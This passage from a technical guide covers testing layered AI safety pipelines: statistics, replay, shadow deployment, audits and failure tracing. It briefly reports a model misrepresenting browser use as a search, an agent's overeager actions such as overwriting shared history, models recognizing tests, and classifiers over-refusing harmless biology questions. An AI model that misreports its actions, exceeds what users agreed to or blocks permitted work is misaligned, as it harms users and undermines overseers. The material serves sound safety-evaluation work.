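|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 78 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Second possibility | 68 | 12 | 20 | 0 |

McNemar's test uses only the scenarios where the two versions have different outcomes, because the others don't show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of these scenarios would be equally likely to favor A or B. In the first possibility, B wins 10 of 12, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur by chance 3.9% of the time. In the second, B wins 20 of 32, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time. The improvement is eight points in both, but only the first is reasonably good evidence that B is better.

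If the outcomes differ in five scenarios and all five favor B, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is 6.25%, just above the usual 5% threshold. With six scenarios, it is 3.1%. If two versions differ on fewer than six scenarios, the difference can't be statistically significant at that threshold, however good the new version is.

Placing Qwen3.5-9B in front of GPT-4o-mini reduced false alarms on Ge's Chinese set from 15 to 9 (McNemar's test, p = 0.041). A confirmation cascade can't raise more false alarms than its second judge does alone, so any difference had to be a reduction, and its size is more useful to know than the test result. The extra judge removed 6 of the 15 false alarms, or 40%, with a Wilson interval from 20% to 64%. That is a wide range for a team deciding whether the additional delay is worthwhile.

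For the difference between two accuracies, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing. In their simulations, intervals from the normal approximation were again too narrow on small sets, even with paired data.

When two versions of a pipeline each run every scenario several times, the tester should average the runs within each scenario before comparing the versions, because treating each run as a separate scenario would exaggerate the evidence. For variants of a scenario, the important correlation is between the differences in the two versions' results, which is high when the new version tends to help or hurt on a whole group of related cases at once.

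That correlation can matter even when it is small. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures it for nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 14 subjects. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001. But with an average of 859 questions per subject, the formula for related cases gives a factor of 1 + 858 × 0.001, or about 1.86, so the comparison needs almost twice as many questions as it would with independent questions.

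## Checking test results against real traffic

A confidence interval applies only to cases like those in the test. To learn whether a pipeline does as well in use, a team has to run it on real cases. The team can start by replaying recorded cases, then run the pipeline on live traffic without acting on its verdicts, then release it to a limited group of users, and keep auditing its decisions after the full release.

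### Replaying recorded cases

For the invoice pipeline, a team could run last quarter's requests, invoices and proposed transfers through a new version of the judge. No money is at risk, because the real transfers happened months ago. The cases also have their natural proportions and the suppliers' untidy wording, which are hard for a scenario writer to reproduce.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested replay at OpenAI as a way to predict how often a new model will misbehave. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze their predictions before looking at the rates measured after release. The whole study covers about 1.3 million conversations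 from four releases.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median prediction of how often a behavior would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

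Most of the large errors arose because the replay environment differed from the live one. Williams and colleagues found this by replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the live rates but often didn't. Any team can run the same check by replaying its current pipeline's traffic through that pipeline and comparing the new verdicts with the logged ones.

Replay was most useful for detecting change. Among misbehaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13. But across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, replay beat a no-change baseline in only 11.

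Replayed conversations are also hard to recognize as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same as for real traffic (5.4%). It classified almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests.

However, a replay can't show what an agent would have done after a different decision, such as the new judge blocking a transfer that the old one allowed. Agents also need working tools, and repeating recorded actions with real tools could do damage. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools when it replayed 120,000 coding sessions by its employees' agents.

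Using real traffic raises considerable privacy concerns because the records contain whatever users typed. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It also left out business customers and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file. A fraudulent invoice would usually be an attachment, so this data set would be useless for testing the invoice pipeline.

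OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators rarely get even filtered records, so it tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as a substitute. The average prediction from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, which is still good enough for rough estimates. With OpenAI's own recent data, the factor was 1.75.

If the aim is only to compare two versions of a pipeline, reviewers can label just the cases where the verdicts differ. They will miss harmful cases that both versions allow, though.

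### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the new pipeline receives live requests and records its verdicts while the existing safeguards make the decisions. This avoids most of the errors that come from reconstructing an old environment, and users don't notice the test.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a two-stage system this way at Anthropic. The system is meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on signals the model already produces while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the final score combines the scores from both stages.

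The system ran in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe had escalated. Synthetic scenarios could not supply either rate, because both depend on what people actually ask.

The 0.05% refusal rate includes any correct refusals, but even if every refusal was a mistake, the false alarm rate would be only about 0.05%. The team gets this upper limit without labeling any cases.

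Comparing refusal rates between systems takes more care. Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the previous generation, a fall of 87%. But in their own comparison of four systems, the previous generation refused only 0.073%, so the fall is about a third. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.036% and 0.038%. The final system improved more clearly on computation, using 3.5% as much as the previous generation.

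Shadow deployment can also expose faults on a much smaller scale. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a checker that searches an AI system's daily output for plausible but invented content. Its first run on real output revealed a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed while the checker's verdicts still had no effect. Before reading the shadow results, Wu also set the conditions for switching the checker on, so that wanting it to succeed couldn't influence the decision.

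Over the next 12 days of live operation, the checker flagged nothing, so Wu reports its positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) as undefined. There may have been no failures to find, or the checker may have missed them all, or it may not have been running. Wu had reason to suspect the last two, because the checker had caught none of four new kinds of failure in earlier tests, and its live mode had silently done nothing at one point during development. Sending a known bad case through the live system every day would at least show that the checker is running.

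The main drawbacks of a shadow deployment are that it needs extra computing and stores private data. The new pipeline also doesn't protect anyone during the trial. If it correctly flags a fraudulent transfer that the old safeguards allow, the money is still lost unless someone is reading the log and intervenes.

### Why real traffic reveals few misses

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its pipeline stops 90 of these and wrongly blocks 500 harmless requests. Reviewers can read all 590 blocked requests and measure the false alarm rate almost exactly. The ten harmful requests it missed are among the 999,410 that got through. If the reviewers read 10,000 of those at random, they would have about a 10% chance of finding even one miss.

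Real misses tend to enter a data set only when somebody notices them. Anthropic collected its 52 real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set omits harmful actions that nobody noticed, which a judge may also find harder to detect.

Even a small set of real misses can show why a judge fails. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data are poorly suited to exposing this weakness, because the error is about what the user wanted.

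To observe enough misses to measure, testers have to supply the harmful cases. Cunningham and colleagues hired people to attack their system, and in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts these testers found one serious weakness. That result shows how hard the system is for skilled attackers to defeat. It can't be combined with the 0.05% refusal rate into a single accuracy figure, because the two results describe different populations of requests. Similarly, auto mode missed 7% of the synthetic attacks prepared by the safety company Apollo Research, but Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

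### Limited release

Once the pipeline starts blocking, a team can see how people and agents respond. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for each block and can try again. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A shadow deployment can't test this rule, because the agent never receives a refusal.

Errors in a limited release harm fewer people. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a research preview on the Team plan, with other business customers to follow. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for individual and Team subscribers, while Enterprise customers still had to choose it. People who sign up for a preview may be more careful or more experienced than later users, so error rates measured during the preview may not hold for everyone.

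A company can also release a model widely but start with a very strict pipeline. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards pass blocked questions to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered the switch the day after launch. The question soon got a normal answer.

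Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at first. In August, it retrained the classifier and reduced these switches by about 85%. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session from September. But Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, which still block some harmless requests.

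These figures are reductions in the number of interventions, and a classifier that had stopped working would reduce them by 100%. Anthropic checked that the retrained biology classifier still generally responded to harmful and risky research content, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate. The 85% reduction is therefore good evidence of less inconvenience but weak evidence about safety.

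### An audit of 20,000 conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public audit of a layered safeguard in real use. It examines how Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, responds to signs of suicide risk and of self-injury without suicidal intent. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth received funding from the company.

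Ash's safeguard has two parts. The conversational model is trained to recognize risk and offer crisis resources, such as the 988 telephone line in the United States. The second part is a safety classifier, a confirmation cascade of a fast model and a slower language model, which reads the user's messages but not the conversational model's replies. If the classifier finds risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. A user therefore receives help if either the conversational model or the classifier responds.

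Stamatis and colleagues drew 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. A judge model read each conversation four times. If it flagged a conversation that the safety classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed the conversation, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed in 97% of cases.

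| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| The safety classifier had also found risk | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Psychologists reviewed the rest | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| The conversational model had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| The user had received none | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In September, one flag in four readings was enough for a review, but this produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with. In December, the researchers required three flags, so the lower counts that month don't mean that fewer users were at risk.

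The conversational model caught 77 of the 80 risk conversations that the classifier missed. Its conditional miss rate is 3.8%, with a Wilson interval from 1.3% to 10.5%. A test of the classifier alone would have counted all 80 as misses. The classifier's sensitivity is uncertain because the psychologists didn't review the 456 conversations that it had flagged. It caught at most 85% of the risk conversations among the 800 (456 of 536), which would be the figure if all 456 involved risk.

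The conversational model can catch risks that the classifier misses. In one conversation, which few scenario writers would have thought of, a user explained a private code in which shapes and colors stood for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier detected nothing, but the conversational model recognized the meaning and offered crisis resources.

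All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the very end. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, Ash calmed the user without offering resources, though the user had received them a week earlier. Stamatis and colleagues rightly count all three as failures because the safeguard was supposed to provide resources each time.

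Public test sets gave much less information about this safeguard. On two of the four that Stamatis and colleagues tried, Ash's conversational model and all the general-purpose models scored close to 100%, so those sets can't rank the models and leave almost no failures to study. Stamatis and colleagues also ran the conversational model without the classifier, so the results don't show how the two parts work together. On another set, Ash gave harmful replies 6.2% of the time and the other models 17% to 52%, but that set contains only 30 prompts, each repeated 100 times.

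### Zero failures in 600 conversations

The 80 confirmed cases can't include any that the judge missed. To look for missed cases, clinicians read a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without seeing the judge's or the classifier's verdicts. They found risk in six, and the conversational model had given crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.50%, which Stamatis and colleagues present as a limit on the false-negative rate in the population.

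The arithmetic is correct, but the limit applies to the failure rate across all 600 conversations, and 594 of them contained no risk for the safeguard to miss. A chatbot that never offered crisis resources would have failed in six conversations, or only 1%. The share of harmful cases that the safeguard misses has to be estimated from the six conversations with risk. With no failures in six, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 39%.

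The same audit therefore supports very different figures, depending on the denominator.

| Failures | Rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20,000 | 0.015% | All sampled conversations, if the audit found every failure |
| 3 of 800 | 0.38% | Conversations that the judge flagged, many without real risk |
| 3 of 80 | 3.8% | Confirmed risk conversations that the classifier missed |
| 0 of 600 | At most 0.50% | All conversations, almost all without risk |
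| 0 of 6 | At most 39% | Conversations with risk |

The rest of the audit makes a miss rate near 39% unlikely, however. If 1% of conversations involve risk, as in the random sample, the full set contains about 200 such conversations. Three failures would then be a miss rate of 1.5%. Allowing for sampling error in the 1% estimate, the miss rate could be between about 0.7% and 3.3%.

This estimate assumes that the judge flagged every failure, which Stamatis and colleagues tested in two ways. The judge had flagged all six risk conversations in the random sample, and the exact confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. At 54%, there would be about 5.5 failures instead of 3. They also checked 318 September conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice and found no failures, so the stricter threshold in December probably hid few failures.

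Both checks are useful, but the range from 3 to 5.5 is too narrow. It does not account for chance variation in the count of three, which is compatible with a long-run average of almost nine. It is also valid only if the judge detects failed conversations as easily as the others. If indirect language leads to errors by both Ash and the judge, the judge would miss the same conversations that Ash failed. Stamatis and colleagues warn that a random sample of this size could contain no examples of rare kinds of miss.

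A random sample would have to be large to show that the miss rate among risk conversations is below 5%. It would need about 60 risk conversations with none missed, and at 1% prevalence, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 conversations to find them.

Other deployment figures are also hard to compare because their denominators differ. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, while Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% of queries. The apparent hundredfold difference would shrink to fivefold if each session contained 20 queries and only one query triggered the safeguards in each affected session, because 5% of sessions would then be 0.25% of queries. The two systems also cover different subjects, so the comparison would be unfair even if the units matched.

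Anthropic's audit of auto mode uses a narrower denominator, covering only sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety monitoring had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode's advantage would carry over to all sessions only if the monitoring flagged both kinds about equally often. If it had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates among all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

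### Continuing the audit

An audit covers traffic from one period. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) explains that a safety classifier's verdicts get worse as usage changes and attackers adapt, and proposes a warning signal that doesn't require labeled cases. Such a signal can prompt a team to draw a new sample, but people still have to label it to find out what has gone wrong.

Ongoing audits also require a company to keep private data. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic retains Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and reduce false alarms. Slingshot AI can't publish the Ash conversations, so outsiders can't check the psychologists' labels. Even a good audit finds a failure only after a user has experienced it.

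To find harm that every layer missed, reviewers have to read cases that no layer flagged. Reviewers' time is usually the tightest limit, so it is tempting to skip these cases, which are tedious to read and usually turn up nothing. Suppose a pipeline lets through 9,000 cases that one layer flagged and 990,000 that none did, and reviewers read 500 of each. If they find 50 harmful cases in the flagged sample, the estimated total among flagged cases is 900. A single harmful case in the unflagged sample implies a total of about 1,980 among unflagged cases, although an estimate based on one case is very uncertain.

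## When component and end-to-end results disagree

A team's component and end-to-end results may conflict. The table lists the four possible combinations, where "good" means a result meets the target the team set before testing.

| Component results | End-to-end result | Likely explanations | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The pipeline works on cases like these, or both sets of cases are too easy | Check in the log that harmful cases reached every layer |
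| Good | Poor | Layers miss the same cases, information gets lost between them, or the scenarios contain something the component tests lack | Trace each failure |
| Poor | Good | Another layer covers for the weak one, or few scenarios depend on it | Remove the other layers one at a time and rerun |
| Poor | Poor | The weak component may be causing the failures, perhaps along with other faults | Replace its output with the correct output before repairing it |

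The last row needs a check because the weak component may not have caused the scenario to fail. The tester can rerun the failed scenarios with the component's correct output supplied. If most still fail, repairing the component will achieve little.

### A good score that hides a broken layer

The numbers in this example are invented. A simplified version of the invoice pipeline has a screen, a judge and an escalation agent, but no permission check. Either the screen or the judge can block a payment, and every blocked payment goes to the escalation agent. In component tests, the screen catches 180 of 200 harmful cases, the judge catches 184 of a separate 200, and the escalation agent responds properly to 190 of 200 cases forwarded to it.

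Suppose a faulty update makes the screen let everything through. The judge still catches 92% of harmful cases and the escalation agent handles 95% of those properly, so the pipeline reaches the correct outcome in 0.92 × 0.95 = 87.4% of harmful cases. A team that requires at least 34 correct outcomes in 40 scenarios would approve this pipeline 77% of the time.

The fault is obvious from the log, because a working screen would flag about 36 of the 40 scenarios and the broken one flags none. In the audit of Ash, the conversational model similarly compensated for most of the classifier's misses.

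The broken screen is worth fixing even though the final score is acceptable, because without it the pipeline depends entirely on the judge. Any attack the judge misses will succeed, and if an update breaks the judge too, every attack will. If the two layers' errors are independent, a working screen cuts the share of harmful cases that get past both from 8% to 0.8%.

### A pipeline that does worse than predicted

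With the screen working again, independence predicts this accuracy on harmful cases:

(1 − 0.10 × 0.08) × 0.95 = 94.2%

Unless the two layers miss cases independently, they could together let through anywhere from 0% to 8% of harmful cases. The component scores are therefore consistent with an accuracy between 0.92 × 0.95 = 87.4% and 1 × 0.95 = 95%, if the escalation agent does equally well on whichever cases it receives.

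The team runs 40 harmful scenarios end to end, and 33 (82.5%) finish correctly, with a Wilson interval from about 68% to 91%.

The independent prediction of 94.2% lies outside this interval. If it were right, seven or more failures in 40 scenarios would occur 0.7% of the time. The component scores behind the prediction are also estimates, and allowing for their uncertainty raises that probability to about 2%. This is fairly strong evidence against the prediction, though a team that runs many such tests will occasionally see a result like this by chance.

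The end-to-end result is no reason to distrust the component scores. They are consistent with a pipeline accuracy of 87.4%, which lies inside the end-to-end test's interval. A pipeline with that accuracy would fail seven or more times in 23% of such tests. The component scores are also uncertain, with intervals of 87% to 95% for the judge and 91% to 97% for the escalation agent. If both true values were at the lower limit and the screen caught nothing that the judge missed, the pipeline's accuracy would be about 80%, which is lower than the test found.

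### Tracing the seven failures

The tester starts with the logged verdicts. The screen missed five of the 40 scenarios and the judge missed four, close to the four and three expected from their component scores. But both layers missed the same three scenarios. If their misses were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be 0.3, and three or more would occur in only one test in 250. The log is therefore more direct evidence against independence than the final score is. In the other four failures, at least one layer flagged the payment, so any fault must be later in the pipeline.

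When reading a log, it helps to look for the first component that received correct input and produced wrong output. A component that only repeats an earlier mistake may appear to have caused the failure. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) introduces an automatic tracing method based on this distinction. The method checks selected handovers between agents and classifies how the receiving agent used the information, for example by misreading it, passing on an existing error or correcting one.

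Next, a second reviewer rechecks the labels without knowing the results. In one scenario marked as a failure, the escalation agent replaced the false account number with the one on the supplier list, released the payment and reported the discrepancy. The scenario's author had accepted only a refusal, but the reviewer considers this outcome just as good. The score rises to 34 of 40, or 85%, with an interval from 71% to 93%. The reviewer also has to check the scenarios that passed, because rechecking the failures alone can only raise the score.

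The tester then runs all 40 scenarios ten more times to separate chance failures from stable faults. Five of the six remaining failures recur every time. The sixth, in which the escalation agent released a payment it should have held, recurs in two of the ten runs. Three scenarios that originally passed fail once each. The pipeline is correct in 86% of the 400 reruns. Rerunning only the six failures would have shown that one of them is intermittent, but would have missed the three scenarios that passed at first and can also fail.

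Replacing the output of one component at a time with ideal output helps locate the stable faults. In the three joint misses, a correct verdict from either the screen or the judge prevents the payment, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two was responsible.

The two stable failures that occur after forwarding need a different substitution. Substituting a correct response from the escalation agent would always fix both, because that response decides the outcome. Keeping the agent and giving it ideal input is more informative. One failure then disappears, because the real message had been cut off before the account number. The other remains, since the agent already had all the facts and still released the payment because the invoice was marked urgent.

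Removing one layer at a time can expose interference between layers. Without the screen, the judge blocks the payment in one of the three joint misses, while the other two remain. The judge's prompt includes the screen's verdict, and in that scenario "no problem found" had led it to approve. Across all 40 scenarios, removing the screen fixes this failure but causes another, in a scenario that only the screen had caught. It is therefore better to keep the screen and hide its verdict from the judge.

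| Failure | Cause | Repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Screen and judge both accept a forged approval from the finance manager | Add a fixed rule that holds payments to unlisted accounts | Unit tests of the rule, then new scenarios with real and forged approvals |
| 3 | The judge relies on the screen's verdict | Remove the verdict from the judge's prompt | The judge's full component test, then all the scenarios |
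| 4 | The message to the escalation agent is cut off | Put the account numbers first and reject incomplete messages | An integration test with very long invoices |
| 5 | The escalation agent gives way to urgency | Change its instructions | New component cases with urgent invoices, both honest and fraudulent |
| 6 | The escalation agent's decisions vary by chance | Require two separate decisions to release a payment | Repeated runs on many cases, including harmless ones |
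| 7 | The scenario's label omitted an acceptable outcome | Correct the label and leave the pipeline alone | A second review of all 40 labels |

The rule in the first row is the permission check that the simplified pipeline lacks. It would also have stopped failure 3, but the judge's reliance on the screen would still cause problems in cases the rule doesn't cover, such as an inflated bill from a listed supplier.

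Rerunning the same 40 scenarios after the repairs shows whether the repairs worked. But the team chose the repairs to fit these scenarios, so a perfect score would no longer be a fair estimate of accuracy. To estimate accuracy fairly, the team needs to run new scenarios.

### How much error comes from earlier stages

Few published evaluations trace every failure by hand, but some measure how much each stage contributes to the errors. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and Sun, 2026) evaluates three classifiers that work in sequence. The first decides whether a tweet is offensive, the second whether the insult has a target, and the third whether the target is an individual, a group or something else. On 1,321 tweets, the sequence got every level right in 71.7% of cases. Ren and colleagues report that 19.6% of the errors began at the first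 stage, where no later stage can correct them.

That share is hard to reconcile with the first classifier's own score. The sequence made about 374 errors, and 19.6% of those is 73 tweets. If the first classifier had misjudged only 73 tweets, its F1, averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets, would be above 0.9, but it was about 0.77 on the same set. The numbers fit much better if the first classifier misjudged 19.6% of all the tweets. It would then account for roughly 69% of the errors, and improving it should come first.

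The study's official test sets cover each level separately, so no public test tweet has labels for all three, and the researchers had to run the end-to-end test on their validation set. A team that writes component cases for a pipeline can avoid this problem by recording the correct output of every stage from the start.

Evaluators can avoid blaming the wrong stage by scoring each stage only on cases that the earlier stages handled correctly. Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes this procedure for a system in which a router sends each question to one or more specialist agents. The evaluators check document retrieval and the final answer only for correctly routed questions. This keeps routing errors out of the later scores, but those scores may overstate performance on questions in general, because the questions that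 a router handles correctly may also be easier for the agents behind it.

Ideal inputs avoid this selection because every case stays in the test. *PCFBench* (Chen, Shu and Ren, 2026) used them to test a pipeline that proposes improvements to optical fibers. The pipeline's four stages identify the fiber type from an image, estimate the fiber's properties, explain its losses and suggest a design change. The researchers ran the pipeline once with ideal input and once with the earlier stages' actual output.

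| Model and measure | Ideal input from earlier stages | Actual input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, successful design change | 78.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, right fiber type and right direction of change | 38.0% | 21.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Max, successful design change | 75.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max, right fiber type and right direction of change | 44.0% | 29.5% |

With GPT-4o-mini, 34.5% of the proposed changes failed when the final stage received actual input from the earlier stages, and 21.5% failed when it received ideal input. Perfect earlier stages would therefore remove about 38% of the failures, and fixing the rest would require a better final stage.

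The stricter measure, which Chen and colleagues call end-to-end success, is less useful for this comparison because it requires the right fiber type, which ideal input supplies automatically. GPT-4o-mini's score on this measure rose from 21.5% with actual input to 38.0% with ideal input, but that is not evidence that its choice of direction improved. The other published rates imply that with actual input it chose the right direction in about 44% of all cases, more than the 38.0% it achieved with ideal input.

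### Automatic methods for finding the responsible agent

Tracing a failure by hand takes too long when a run has hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, which contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. A method must identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

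Two of the strongest recent methods connect steps that use the same information. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error spreads from step to step. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects the steps that contributed to the final result and shows the model only those in detail.

| Method | Test set | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
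| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA, 156 steps on average | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Scores on Who&When Pro are probably high largely because of how its failures were created. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run if it then failed. This makes the labels unusually reliable, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. On runs from the same agent framework, Magentic-One, Guo and colleagues' method found the exact step of the error in 80.9% of the runs with inserted errors and 31.0% of the natural failures.

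Naming the right agent is much easier than naming the right step. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o picked the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built Who&When cases but the right step in only 6.9%. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) also points out that a few agents cause most failures in some systems, so guessing one of them can often be right.

A method can score well at naming the exact step where a run failed without reading the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examines customer-service agents that usually failed by giving up. On three groups of runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. By convention, the label for these failures marks the step where the agent gave up, and replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures.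 Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule of this kind. Some methods do show skill by that measure. On the machine-generated part of Who&When, the best such rule is right 16% of the time, and the best published method they cite is right 52% of the time.

The labels are uncertain too. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and found the label doubtful in 14. Some runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own error, and in others two agents had acted wrongly. GPT-5 found the labeled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones.

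Ma and colleagues therefore treat a suspected cause as a hypothesis, which they test by editing the suspected step, rerunning everything after it and checking whether the task succeeds. This turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes on their two main sets of tasks, and it confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the hypotheses. They also found that several edits could each repair the same failure, as with the joint misses in the invented pipeline. In *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents similarly varies the model, the instructions and the tools separately in replays. It labels a failure "multi-cause" or "unknown" if it can't isolate the cause.

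At their current accuracy, these methods are good for suggesting where to look first. A safety pipeline with three or four layers is small enough to test each suspected component by substitution, which gives much stronger evidence than a model's reading of the log.

### Dividing a fixed budget

People's time is often the main constraint. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an expert needs two minutes to write and label a component case and 30 minutes for a scenario. The set of 600 component cases in the worked example would then take 20 hours, as would the set of 40 scenarios.

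Another ten hours would be enough for 300 component cases or 20 scenarios. If end-to-end accuracy stayed at 82.5%, the 20 scenarios would reduce its margin of error from about 11.6 points to 9.5. Using all 300 component cases to test the escalation agent would reduce the margin of error on its score from 3.1 points to 1.9.

Neither purchase would show how often the screen and the judge miss the same cases, which is why the predicted accuracy ranges from 87.4% to 95%. Before spending on anything else, the team should run the screen on the judge's 200 cases and the judge on the screen's 200. This takes only some computing time and no new writing, and it produces 400 shared cases, provided the cases contain the information both layers need.

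New component cases should go where they most affect the prediction. If the layers are independent, a one-point fall in the escalation agent's score lowers the pipeline's accuracy by 0.99 points. A one-point fall in the screen's score lowers it by only 0.08, because the judge catches most of what the screen misses. To make the prediction as precise as possible, the number of cases for each component should be proportional to:

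effect of a one-point change × √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the component's score. The formula divides 600 cases into about 50 for the screen, 60 for the judge and 490 for the escalation agent. Following it exactly would be a mistake, because it assumes independence and because 50 cases would contain only about five of the screen's misses, too few to compare with the judge's. But it is a good reason to give the escalation agent more than a third of the cases.

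The team can base the number of scenarios on the rarest interaction fault it wants to find. A fault that affects one in 20 harmful cases has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 40 independent scenarios and a 95% chance in 60. If the budget doesn't allow that many, the scenarios should at least cover every handover between components.

The team should save some of the budget for after the repairs. With 40 hours in total, it could hold back ten, enough for 20 new scenarios. Later changes inside one component mostly need component cases, while changes to what components pass to each other need scenarios.

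### What a report should state

For the invented pipeline, an honest claim would be that it reached the correct outcome in 34 of 40 synthetic harmful scenarios (85%, 95% Wilson interval 71% to 93%), after a reviewer corrected one label. To let a reader check a claim like this, the report should also state:

- the number of harmless scenarios and how many of them the pipeline wrongly stopped
- what counted as a correct outcome, who labeled the scenarios, and how many labels changed after anyone had seen the results
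- where the scenarios came from, how many separate templates they represent, and how often each one ran
- the versions, prompts and settings of every component, and which parts of the live system the test replaced
- each component's errors as counts, with a note on whether its inputs were ideal or forwarded
- how many harmful cases reached each layer, how many it stopped, and how many got past all of them
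- how the tester counted escalations, timeouts, unreadable verdicts and runs in which the agent never attempted the harmful action
- whether the team changed the pipeline after seeing its results on these scenarios
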